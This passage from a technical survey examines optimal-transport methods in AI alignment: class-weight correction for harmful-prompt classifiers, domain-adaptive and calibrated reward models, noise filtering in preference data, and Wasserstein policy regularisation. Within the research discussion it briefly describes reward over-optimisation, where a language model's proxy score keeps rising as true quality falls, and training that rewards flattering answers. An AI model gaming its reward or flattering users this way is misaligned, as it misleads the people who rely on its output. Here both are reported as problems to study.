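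The usual remedy is to weight each source example by its class's share of the target divided by that class's share of the source. In the example above, harmful prompts get a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and benign ones get $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that if each class has the same distribution in both domains, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the error on the source class with the highest error rate.

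These weights require the target proportions, which developers can sometimes estimate without labels. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful source prompts, 10% of benign ones, and 45% of all target prompts. If the first two rates still hold in the target, the harmful share $p$ satisfies $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.45$, so $p = 0.5$. But if the classifier flags only half of the harmful Korean prompts, it flags 30% of the target prompts, and the estimate falls to 29% even though the true share is still 50%.

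*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2021) allows each class to look different in the new domain. The method divides the target data into as many clusters as there are classes, uses transport to match clusters to classes, and estimates each class's share of the target data from the size of its cluster. This works if each class forms one cluster that lies closest to the same class in the source data, but prompts may well cluster by topic instead of by harm.

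Another option is to relax the requirement that the distributions match. *Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation* (Dhouib and Maghsudi, 2022) links this relaxation to class weights and shows that it handles label shift better when it accounts for the source classes. The experiments use only toy data.

### A direct test of the marginals

In *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026) tested how much the marginals harm label transfer in practice. They kept the embedding fixed, solved an entropic unbalanced transport problem, and gave each target point the class that sent it the most mass.

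Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues' main source dataset contains 802,132 cells of seven types, separated from tissue before measurement. The target cells come from the same kind of tissue but were measured in place with a different technique. The second dataset, Office-Home, has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of object in four visual styles. There, they varied the number of source images in each class independently of how easy the class was to recognise.

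With equal weights, the method failed on the cell data in the predicted way. Endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, were scarce in the source. The method correctly labeled only 5% of endothelial cells, although every cell it labeled endothelial was one. It correctly labeled 95% of the cell type most common in the source, a group of immune cells, but only 19% of the cells it gave that label were of that type.

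In a separate comparison, three transport solvers found 1% to 2% of the endothelial cells, while a vote among each cell's nearest neighbours in the same embedding found about 30%, so the embedding was not the main problem. Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues then examined 33 cases in which a class had fewer than 0.15 source points per target point. The largest source class received the most misdirected mass in 30 of these cases, and the nearest class did so in none of the 33.

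In 30 of the 33 cases, confidence in the errors was also high, at 85% of its normal level. Five error detectors passed only 10 of 135 checks between them. A developer who sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss most of these errors.

The correction divides each class's share of the target equally among that class's source points. In the earlier example with 100 source prompts, each of the 10 harmful ones would get a mass of 0.05 instead of 0.01. The table shows accuracy and macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and averages the scores with equal weight.

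| Source marginal | Cells, macro-F1 | Cells, accuracy | Images, macro-F1 | Images, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per point | 0.322 | 39% | 0.359 | 44% |
| Equal weight per class | 0.512 | 56% | 0.396 | 45% |
| Proportions from a nearest-neighbour vote | 0.556 | 62% | 0.428 | 52% |
| Proportions from a transport method (JCPOT) | 0.505 | 60% | 0.434 | 54% |
| True proportions | 0.623 | 72% | 0.515 | 61% |

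The best estimates closed 69% of the accuracy gap on cells and 59% on images, and 78% and 48% of the gap in macro-F1. Three standard estimators that assume label shift closed only 5% to 18% of the accuracy gap on cells, probably because the change of technique altered how every cell type looked. Even a rough estimate can help, since moving the proportions just 30% of the way from source to target gave half the improvement for the scarce classes.

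The controls support this explanation. Assigning the corrected masses to the wrong classes gave worse results than the default. On a dataset whose source and target had the same class proportions, weighting every class equally didn't improve average recall and lowered accuracy in all five tissues. However, the correction takes mass away from common classes, and recall for the immune cells fell from 95% to 75%. The evidence on scarce cell types is also narrow, because the main cell comparison contains only three combinations of data split and scarce class, compared with 235 in the image data.

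Relaxing the marginals helped less than correcting them. On images, the loosest setting raised recall for scarce classes by 21 percentage points, while using the true proportions raised it by 37. Relaxation therefore achieved more than half the improvement without an estimate of the target proportions, though Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues call this recovery limited. Relaxing the marginals made no significant difference once they were correct.

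On cells, a simple nearest-neighbour vote with no correction scored a macro-F1 of 0.553, almost the same as transport with the best estimated proportions. Dividing the votes by each class's share of the source raised this to 0.571 without using any information about the target. Transport was clearly better only when given the true proportions, scoring 0.623 against 0.577 for a vote that also used them. On images, a linear classifier with balanced class weights scored 0.533, slightly above transport with the true proportions in a separate run. The correction fixes a serious flaw in transport, but these results don't show that transport is the best way to carry labels.

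### Tests on hate speech and reward models

There is much less evidence from alignment. *Transferring Knowledge via Neighborhood-Aware Optimal Transport for Low-Resource Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2022) adapts the joint method to three collections of online comments, in which hate speech makes up 27% to 54% of the comments. It uses unbalanced transport and includes 400 labelled target comments in the classifier's training data, so the target is partly labelled.

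The best of the method's four variants matched or beat every other approach tested in five of six transfers. In the sixth, training on the source and then on the target scored 79.8, against 77.2 for the best variant. This comparison favors the method because it uses the best of four variants for each transfer. Averaged over all six transfers, each variant scored about 71, while training on a mixture of source and target comments scored 69.7. Scores often varied by two or three points between runs. Removing the label term from the transport cost lowered scores more than removing the embedding distance, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the target labels.

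*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains reward models on preferences from one domain and unlabelled answers from another. A critic estimates $W_1$ between the two domains' embeddings, and the reward model learns to reduce this distance while fitting the preferences from the first domain. The paper justifies this with a Lipschitz bound like the one in the previous section. The table gives accuracy at choosing the preferred answer, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human scores.

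| Transfer | Source preferences only | With the critic | Target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Clean text to noisy internet posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten safety examples to a full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92% | 100% |
| Parts of essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The safety result is encouraging, though accuracy ranged from 85% to 97% depending on which ten examples the model saw. The critic closed little of the gap on essays, the result that matters most for training AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. A simpler baseline, which also trained the model to write the preferred source answers, had a slightly higher rank correlation. Wu and Choudhury's baselines don't include MMD or another kind of critic, so the improvements may not depend on Wasserstein distance.

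Preference data also avoid the problem of unequal proportions. Every comparison has one preferred and one rejected answer, so the two classes are equally common in both domains. During RLHF, Wu and Choudhury repeatedly adapted a reward model to a language model's latest answers, and the language model learned more quickly when to refuse a request. But the balance can disappear as the language model improves, because most of its answers become good while half of the answers in the original comparisons are rejected ones. Matching the two distributions could then push good new answers towards rejected old ones.

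Wu and Choudhury describe another possible failure. Suppose the source task is to pick the one vegetable among fruits, and the target task is to pick the one fruit among vegetables. The model could match the embeddings of fruits and vegetables, achieve a low Wasserstein distance, and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is wrong on the target task.

Probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, would be another natural test of transport. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and conversations with many turns. Developers can easily collect unlabelled examples of both, but the paper doesn't test transport.

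The arithmetic of the marginals is the same for prompts and activations as for cells, but the improvements may differ in size. Harmful requests can be far rarer than any of the cell types, which makes their share hard to estimate. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful and, in testing, a classifier flagged 90% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones. If the rate for benign requests rises to 2% in deployment, the calculation above gives a harmful share of 1.2%, twelve times the true value. A developer can catch this mistake by reading a few hundred flagged requests. About 53% of them would be harmful if the estimate were right, but only about 4% are.

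## Can transport calibrate reward models?

The reward models in the previous section only had to pick the better of two answers. Some uses, such as having a system say "I don't know" when it will probably fail, also need calibrated scores, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should turn out to be right. Transport can give a set of scores the same distribution as a set of real success rates, but this doesn't make them calibrated, because the answers that score 0.8 may still be right far more or less than 80% of the time.

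### Matching distributions is not calibration

Suppose two answers have true success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.2. The scores and the true probabilities have the same distribution, with half the mass at 0.2 and half at 0.8, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero and the optimal map leaves both scores unchanged. The distance is zero even though each score is wrong by 0.6, because it does not depend on which score belongs to which answer.

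The quantile map from the first section can correct a model that ranks answers well but is too confident. If the scores were 0.7 and 0.9, the map would send them to 0.2 and 0.8. But it never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

Calibration isn't enough either. A model that predicts 0.5 for both answers is perfectly calibrated, since half of all attempts succeed, but its predictions don't distinguish between the answers. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn that the expected calibration error, a common measure, can give such a model a good score. It groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the success rate in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight. The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between each prediction and its own outcome, or here its true probability.

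| Scores for the two answers | $W_1$ | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Brier score puts the three rows in the right order.

### A quantile function for each hidden state

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Users often read its score as the probability that a language model will reach the correct answer from that step. This probability depends on which language model continues the solution, but the process reward model doesn't receive that information. Park and colleagues found that popular process reward models overestimate this probability, especially for weak language models and hard problems.

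Overestimates don't matter if a developer only wants the best of several solutions, because any increasing change to the scores leaves the ranking intact. They do matter for deciding how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, this gives 7 attempts when $p = 0.5$ and 44 when $p = 0.1$. If the score is 0.5 and the truth is 0.1, seven attempts contain a correct solution only 52% of the time.

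To estimate the true probabilities, Park and colleagues took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A language model wrote several solutions to each question. At every step of each solution, the researchers generated continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer. These shares are noisy. With eight continuations, a step with a true success probability of 0.05 has a 66% chance of showing no successes.

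They then trained a new output layer by quantile regression, which predicts chosen quantiles of the success rate instead of a single value. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalizes overestimation nine times as heavily as underestimation of the same size. The loss is therefore lowest when about 10% of the success rates fall below the prediction, which gives a cautious value of $p$ for the formula above. But the user has to choose the quantiles before training, and the method doesn't prevent the predicted 60% quantile from being lower than the 50% one.

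Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, replace quantile regression with conditional optimal transport, which learns a separate map for each hidden state. The hidden state is the activation from which the process reward model computes its score. The method works as follows:

1. A small network compresses the hidden state, which has thousands of coordinates, into a shorter vector.
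2. Two larger networks, $f$ and $g$, take this vector and a number $x$. Their design makes them convex in $x$ for every hidden state.
3. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ in alternation, using the dual form of the transport problem.
4. The derivative of $g$ with respect to $x$ is the transport map.

The derivative of a convex function never decreases, so the predicted quantiles can't cross. The user can also ask for any quantile after training.

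This solves the problem of the swapped scores if the two answers have different hidden states, because the method uses a different map for each and can raise one score while lowering the other. Quantile regression also uses the hidden state, so this advantage comes from the conditioning, not from transport. Transport adds a guarantee that the quantiles don't cross and lets the user choose any quantile. Sorting the quantiles predicted by quantile regression and interpolating between them would achieve much the same.

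A quantile function is the optimal map from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but Ma and colleagues describe the source as the distribution of raw scores for a given hidden state. A hidden state normally determines its score, so that distribution is a single point, and a map can't spread a single point over a range of quantiles. The target distribution is also hard to observe. Each hidden state usually has only one measured success rate, so the networks have to estimate the rest of the distribution from similar states.

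### How much did calibration improve?

Ma and colleagues tested their method on solutions by six language models, using a process reward model from the Qwen family. The test problems came from MATH500 and from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Language model | MATH500, raw scores | MATH500, transport | MATH500, quantile regression | AIME, raw scores | AIME, transport | AIME, quantile regression |
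|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

On average, transport reduced the error by 69.5% on MATH500, compared with 47.1% for quantile regression. On AIME, the reductions were 51.6% for transport and 25.2% for quantile regression. The AIME results are better evidence because the MATH500 figures include the questions that Ma and colleagues used for training.

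Forecasts can still be bad after a large relative improvement. After transport, the calibration error for R1-Qwen on AIME was 0.42, so the predictions were off by about 42 percentage points on average. In Park and colleagues' tests, R1-Qwen solved about 14% of AIME problems in a single attempt, so a forecast of zero for every step would have had an error of roughly 0.14. By the same reasoning, the zero forecast would have had a lower error than transport on AIME for all six models. The calibrated scores were therefore far from usable probabilities. The zero forecast is not a practical alternative, though, because it would be useless for deciding which problems to give more attempts, and a developer might not know in advance that the problems are so hard.

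The comparison with quantile regression also gives transport two advantages. Ma and colleagues' quantile regression is a single linear layer, while their transport method uses several nonlinear networks. They also use the mean of the predicted distribution for transport but the median for quantile regression, and calibration concerns the mean. If 60% of similar steps always fail and 40% always succeed, the median success probability is 0, but the calibrated prediction is the mean, 0.4.

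Park and colleagues' own quantile regression had errors of 0.004 to 0.098 on AIME, far below the 0.42 to 0.55 in the table. Their raw scores also had smaller errors than the table's, from 0.24 to 0.51, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, nobody has shown that transport beats a well-built quantile regression. Transport may well beat simpler corrections such as temperature scaling, which adjusts every score by the same rule. Park and colleagues found that such corrections often helped with weak models but typically failed on AIME.

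Ma and colleagues list two main limits. The method depends on how well the original model ranks solutions, and it is sensitive to differences between training and test problems. Both limits appeared when they replaced the Qwen process reward model with an older one, Math-Shepherd. On AIME, transport then increased the calibration error by 48% on average, and quantile regression by 56%. For R1-Llama, the error with transport rose from 0.22 to 0.54. A developer who calibrates on easy problems could therefore make the scores less well calibrated on hard ones without noticing.

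A full distribution helps choose the number of attempts. Suppose the success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Putting the average of 0.5 into the formula gives 7 attempts. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of at least one success over the whole distribution, which gives 38. In their tests, raw scores led to almost the same number of attempts whatever the target probability $C$, whereas the transport method produced a wide range. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts, and R1-Qwen came close to its best accuracy on MATH500 with about a tenth of the maximum budget. The method used calibrated scores only to set how many solutions to generate, and still used raw scores to choose among them.

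### Is an unusual preference a mistake?

Ma and colleagues could check their predictions against mathematics problems with known answers. Most reward models learn from people's judgements, which contain mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use partial transport to ignore judgements that are probably wrong. Their method, SelectiveRM, starts from texts with a label $r_i$ of 1 for good or 0 for bad, and repeats these steps during training:

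1. Compute the reward model's current prediction $\hat r_j$ for each text.
2. Set the cost of matching label $i$ to prediction $j$ as $C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$, where $z$ is a fixed embedding of the text and $\ell$ is the prediction loss.
3. Find the cheapest plan $P$ that moves a share $\kappa$ of the mass.
4. Update the reward model to reduce $\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$.

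This is close to the joint method of Courty and colleagues in the previous section, but it works within one dataset and can leave labels unmatched. Suppose three nearly identical texts have labels 1, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.9 for each. With the usual cross-entropy loss, matching a prediction to a label of 1 gives a loss of about 0.11, while matching it to the 0 gives about 2.30. With $\kappa = 2/3$, the solver leaves the 0 unmatched, so the model never learns from it.

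Pan and colleagues prove a bound on the loss against the true preferences:

$$\text{true loss on } S \ \le\ \text{partial transport cost} + \text{noise remaining in } S.$$

Here $S$ is the set of examples that the plan retains, and the bound doesn't limit the error on the others. If the plan drops every label from one group of users, the model can be completely wrong about what they want without violating the bound. Pan and colleagues argue that little noise remains in $S$ because noisy labels have a high transport cost, but they don't prove it. The proof also requires a bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Cross-entropy, the loss they use in training, meets neither condition.

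#### What the experiments support

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM by flipping 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measuring the mean squared error on clean test labels. The table shows the results.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| ILDE, the best rival method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Full transport, text and label cost | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
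| Partial transport, label cost only | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets, though the next-best method was close on the first two. Language models trained on its scores were also somewhat safer on three benchmarks.

In the fourth row, partial transport achieved 84% to 90% of the improvement without using the distance between texts, so comparing a label with those of similar texts contributed little. This is puzzling, because the version Pan and colleagues describe should barely work. Its objective depends only on the set of labels and the set of predictions, so shuffling the labels among the texts wouldn't change it, and the model would get no information about which texts deserve a high score. The experiment probably kept some link between texts and labels that their description omits.

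If the text distances are large compared with the losses, the solver matches almost every label to the prediction for its own text. SelectiveRM then simply drops the examples with the highest loss. Pan and colleagues compare it with Co-Teaching, which uses two networks to select low-loss examples. Co-Teaching did only slightly better than ordinary training. They don't report the simplest control, which is to drop the 20% of examples with the highest loss in each batch.

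#### When the minority is sincere

SelectiveRM treats a label as probably wrong if it differs from the labels of similar texts. That is reasonable for random flips, the kind of noise used in the experiment. But if 80% of users like blunt medical answers and 20% sincerely prefer cautious ones, the labels can look exactly like those of a population that agrees completely but makes mistakes 20% of the time. SelectiveRM would treat both datasets the same way and discard much of the minority's opinion.

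The share $\kappa$ makes this worse. Pan and colleagues set it to 1 minus the share of labels that the software Cleanlab estimates to be noisy. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human preferences. Nobody knows how many of these are mistakes and how many are real disagreements. On SHP, the rule would discard nearly half of the human judgements. In the three datasets used in the experiment, only 1% to 6% of labels were flagged, so the results don't show what happens when people disagree a lot.

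The rule can also remove correct labels that everyone would agree on. Frias's audit showed that embeddings often place a text close to its reversal. If most texts near "Take 50 mg" recommend a safe dose and are labeled "good", a correct "bad" label on "Take 50 mg" looks like noise.

More data about the annotators would help distinguish slips from real preferences. If the same person gives the same unusual answer a week later, it probably isn't a slip. If unusual answers cluster in one group of annotators, they probably reflect what that group wants. A developer could use SelectiveRM to find labels worth checking, but should read a sample of the labels it discards before training without them.

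### Predicting how opinions spread

Another option is for the reward model to predict disagreement as well. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM), which predicts what share of people would choose each of six categories for a given answer.

| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
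| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The training loss is the transport cost between the predicted and actual shares, where the cost of moving mass between two categories is the difference in their rewards. Matching distributions is the right goal here because the model matches a separate distribution for each answer, so the problem of the swapped scores can't arise.

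Transport also has an advantage over the usual cross-entropy loss because it penalizes more serious mistakes more heavily. Suppose 90% of people call an answer "helpful, harmless" and 10% call it "neutral, harmless". Two models predict the 90% correctly but give only 5% to "neutral, harmless". The first puts the remaining 5% on "not helpful, harmless", and the second puts it on "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy is the same for both, but the transport loss is 0.075 for the first model and 0.175 for the second, whose mistake is more serious.

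But the cost function doesn't distinguish "not helpful, harmless" from "helpful, harmful". Both have the same reward, so moving mass between them has zero transport cost. If 30% of people find an answer useless but safe, a model can predict that 30% find it useful but dangerous without increasing its loss. A developer who wanted to use the predictions to monitor safety would need a cost function that separates these categories.

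Li, Zhang and colleagues also discard the spread and train a language model on only the average reward. An answer that half of people rate 1 and half rate −3 gets the same reward as one that everyone finds useless but harmless. By the duality result in the first section, the error in the average reward can't exceed the transport loss, so a low loss guarantees an accurate average. A model trained to predict the average directly might do as well, but they don't test one.

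The researchers had no data on how real populations rate these answers, so they used a commercial language model to estimate the shares. They then had the model play characters such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager, and used the characters' ratings to adjust the estimates. The resulting distribution is the model's estimate of how people disagree, which may rely on stereotypes.

In the main human test, people compared answers from five versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They preferred the version trained with the transport loss 29.7% of the time, compared with 21.9% for a version trained with what Li, Zhang and colleagues call a Wasserstein loss, 17.8% for the cross-entropy version, 17.0% for a version with a standard reward model, and 13.6% for the model without this training. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't make clear how the Wasserstein loss differs from their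 transport loss, which is already a $W_1$ distance between rewards. The gap of nearly eight points between two similar methods suggests that other details of training, or chance, had a large effect. The test also measures how much people liked the answers, not how accurately DPRM predicts the spread of opinion.

### Margins that depend on transport

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses transport to help reward models separate good answers from bad ones that look similar. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers by minimising $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. APLOT replaces $s$ with $s - \mu$, so the score difference must be larger by $\mu$ to reach the same loss. The margin $\mu$ is supposed to be larger for harder pairs.

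To set the margins, APLOT solves an entropic transport problem between all the preferred answers and all the rejected answers in a training batch. The cost is

$$C_{ij} = \gamma\, S_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta_{ij})\big),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between preferred answer $i$ and rejected answer $j$, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in their scores, and $\sigma$ squeezes that difference into the range from 0 to 1. The margin for pair $i$ is $\mu_i = \sum_j P_{ij} C_{ij}$.

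This cost is high for similar answers, the opposite of the usual choice, so the plan tends to match dissimilar ones. The margin may therefore hardly depend on how similar the two answers in a pair are. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, a batch might contain two pairs with equal scores, where each preferred answer has a similarity of 0.9 to its own rejected answer and 0.1 to the other one. An exact plan matches each preferred answer with the rejected answer from the other pair, and both margins are 0.15. If the similarity within each pair falls to 0.5, the pairs should become easier, but the margins stay at 0.15. With the entropic setting that Li, Feng and colleagues use, the margins even rise slightly, from 0.154 to 0.162.

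The margins are also tiny if we take the formula literally. Each row of the plan sums to 1 divided by the batch size, and no cost exceeds 1, so a batch of 32 can't produce a margin above about 0.03. The fixed margin used for comparison is 1. The code may rescale the plan, but the paper doesn't mention it.

Even so, the reported results are good. The table shows how often a small reward model picked the better answer after training on 40,000 comparisons.

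| Method | Unified Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Fixed margin | 69.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| Best rival on each test | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% | 70.8% |
| APLOT | 73.8% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% |

APLOT also raised the RewardBench score of a strong existing reward model from 92.5% to 94.4%. With 20% of the training labels flipped, it averaged 76.2% on the other three tests, compared with 72.4% for standard training and 75.2% for the best competing method.

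Much of APLOT's improvement over older methods doesn't require a transport plan. Li, Feng and colleagues tested what transport contributes by comparing APLOT with PointMargin, a simpler version that adds up the costs in each row without solving a transport problem. PointMargin learned about as quickly, passing 90% validation accuracy within half an epoch. It also ended up ahead of the older methods, though APLOT finished somewhat higher, at over 94%.

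All of these tests measure ranking. Li, Feng and colleagues don't test calibration, which margins tend to make worse. In standard training, $\sigma(s)$ estimates the share of people who prefer the first answer to the second. If 70% prefer the first, the loss is lowest at a score gap of $s = 0.85$, which correctly gives 70%. With a fixed margin of 1, the loss is lowest at $s = 1.43$, and the model predicts 81%. APLOT's margins vary from pair to pair, but any positive margin pushes the scores apart in the same way when people disagree. A developer who wants to read APLOT's scores as probabilities would have to calibrate them afterwards.

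## Does transport help when training on imperfect rewards?

A well-calibrated reward model still makes mistakes, and training can make them matter more. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000. The mistake hardly matters while the language model rarely gives that answer. But training raises the probability of answers with high scores, so the overrated answer can become common. Reward over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher score still means better output.

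Researchers measure the effect of training on an imperfect reward with two reward models. They train the language model on one, the proxy, and score its answers with a stronger one, the gold model, which stands in for human judgement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the standard result, from a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

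Developers usually deal with imperfect rewards by penalising movement away from the starting model or by improving the reward model. Researchers have also used optimal transport to compare the rewards of good and bad answers, to measure how far a model has moved based on distances between tokens, and to describe the errors a reward model might contain.

### Sorting the rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the two answers to each prompt. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which instead compares all the preferred answers with all the rejected ones. AOT's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the DPO margin, $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, which measures how much training has raised the answer's probability.

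AOT aims for stochastic dominance. One set of rewards dominates another if it is at least as high at every percentile. For example, the rewards 1, 3 and 5 dominate 0, 2 and 4, because $1 > 0$, $3 > 2$ and $5 > 4$. But suppose the preferred answers have rewards 1, 3 and 5, and the rejected answers they are paired with have rewards 4, 0 and 2, in that order. In the first pair the rejected answer has the higher reward, so dominance doesn't guarantee that the model has learned every preference.

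The training loss works as follows:

1. Compute the rewards $u_i$ of the preferred answers in a batch and the rewards $v_i$ of the rejected ones.
2. Sort both lists, so that $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest.
3. Compute $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})$, where $h$ is a convex penalty such as $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ for a difference of $z$.
4. Update the model with this matching held fixed, then sort again for the next batch.

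Because $h$ is convex, the sorted matching has the lowest transport cost. In the example, every sorted difference is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. The same penalty on the actual pairs gives a loss of about 1.05, and the reversed pair accounts for 91% of the pressure on the model to change. AOT gives all three sorted matches equal weight. Its loss never exceeds the loss on the actual pairs, so it can be low while some preferences remain reversed.

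If the data do contain pairs, Melnyk and colleagues offer a second version. It computes the gap in log-probability between the two answers in each pair, then trains the model to make its gaps dominate those of the starting model. This keeps each pair together, but individual pairs can still get worse. If the gaps for two pairs go from 0 and 2 to 3 and 1, the new gaps dominate the old ones even though the second gap shrank.

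The unpaired version of AOT is more useful because it works when users mark single answers as good or bad. However, it may compare a good answer to one prompt with a bad answer to an unrelated one. In the theory behind DPO, the reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt, but unpaired AOT leaves it out even when the prompts differ.

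In 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model Merlinite, trained with AOT, scored among the best of its size on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, though newer models have long overtaken it. *PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides more informative evidence, using AOT as a baseline for its own method. It tested three models against six automated attacks and measured how often they produced harmful content. The rate was lower with AOT than with DPO in all 18 combinations of model and attack, averaging 13.5% against 16.0%.

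Transport in AOT is just sorting. To tell whether the sorting is responsible for AOT's results, we would need to compare AOT with the same loss on randomly matched answers. AOT also doesn't account for mistakes in the data. If people preferred an answer because it flattered them, AOT raises that answer's probability, just as DPO would.

### Distances between tokens

The usual penalty in RLHF limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. Training maximises

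$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word, and "kitten" and "table" 0.01 each. Moving 0.3 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten" gives a KL divergence of about 0.82, and so does moving it to "table". If "kitten" is at distance 1 from "cat" and "table" at distance 4, the transport costs are 0.3 and 1.2.

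Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use this idea to replace the KL penalty. Their method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), computes an entropic transport cost at every position in an answer:

1. Take the next-token probabilities of the current model and the starting model.
2. Keep the 128 likeliest tokens of each model and the token the current model actually chose. Pool the rest into one dummy token.
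3. Run the Sinkhorn algorithm, with the Euclidean distance between token embeddings as the cost. A token can only send mass to its 512 nearest neighbours.
4. Compute $\varphi = \varepsilon \log u$ for the chosen token, where $u$ is its Sinkhorn scaling factor, and subtract $\beta\varphi$ from the reward.

$\varphi$ comes from the dual problem. Up to a constant, it is the rate at which the transport cost would rise if the model made the chosen token slightly more likely. Na and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, which contradicts their derivation and would reward the model for drifting. Their measured penalties rise with KL, so the code probably uses the correct sign.

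The shortcuts in steps 2 and 3 avoid a table of costs with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. With these shortcuts, training takes only 2.5% longer than with KL, but peak memory rises from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

#### Is WPR better than KL?

Na and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to summarise posts and hold conversations. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model trained with the KL penalty. The table shows how often each alternative to the KL penalty won.

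| Penalty | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 4% | 56% |
| Total variation | 5% | 38% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20% | 42% |
| Alpha-divergence | 30% | 52% |
| Chi-squared | 54% | 34% |
| WPR | 61% | 62% |

Total variation ignores distances between tokens, but the jump from 5% to 61% may not be a fair test of how much those distances matter. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, treats a penalty as a fixed number when it updates the model. This gives the right update for KL and WPR, but not for the other penalties as Na and colleagues write them. For total variation, they give each chosen token a penalty of $\tfrac12|1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi|$. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, its penalty is 0.5, while a token with an unchanged probability has none. Training would therefore push the first token's probability down further, away from the starting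 model. Unless the code corrects for this, we can learn little about transport from the other penalties' poor results.

The comparison with ordinary KL doesn't have this problem, and WPR did better than KL on both tasks. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere, with win rates of 56% for a Qwen model and 53% for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. On a set of programming problems, WPR raised the share solved on the first attempt from 8.3% to 8.8%.

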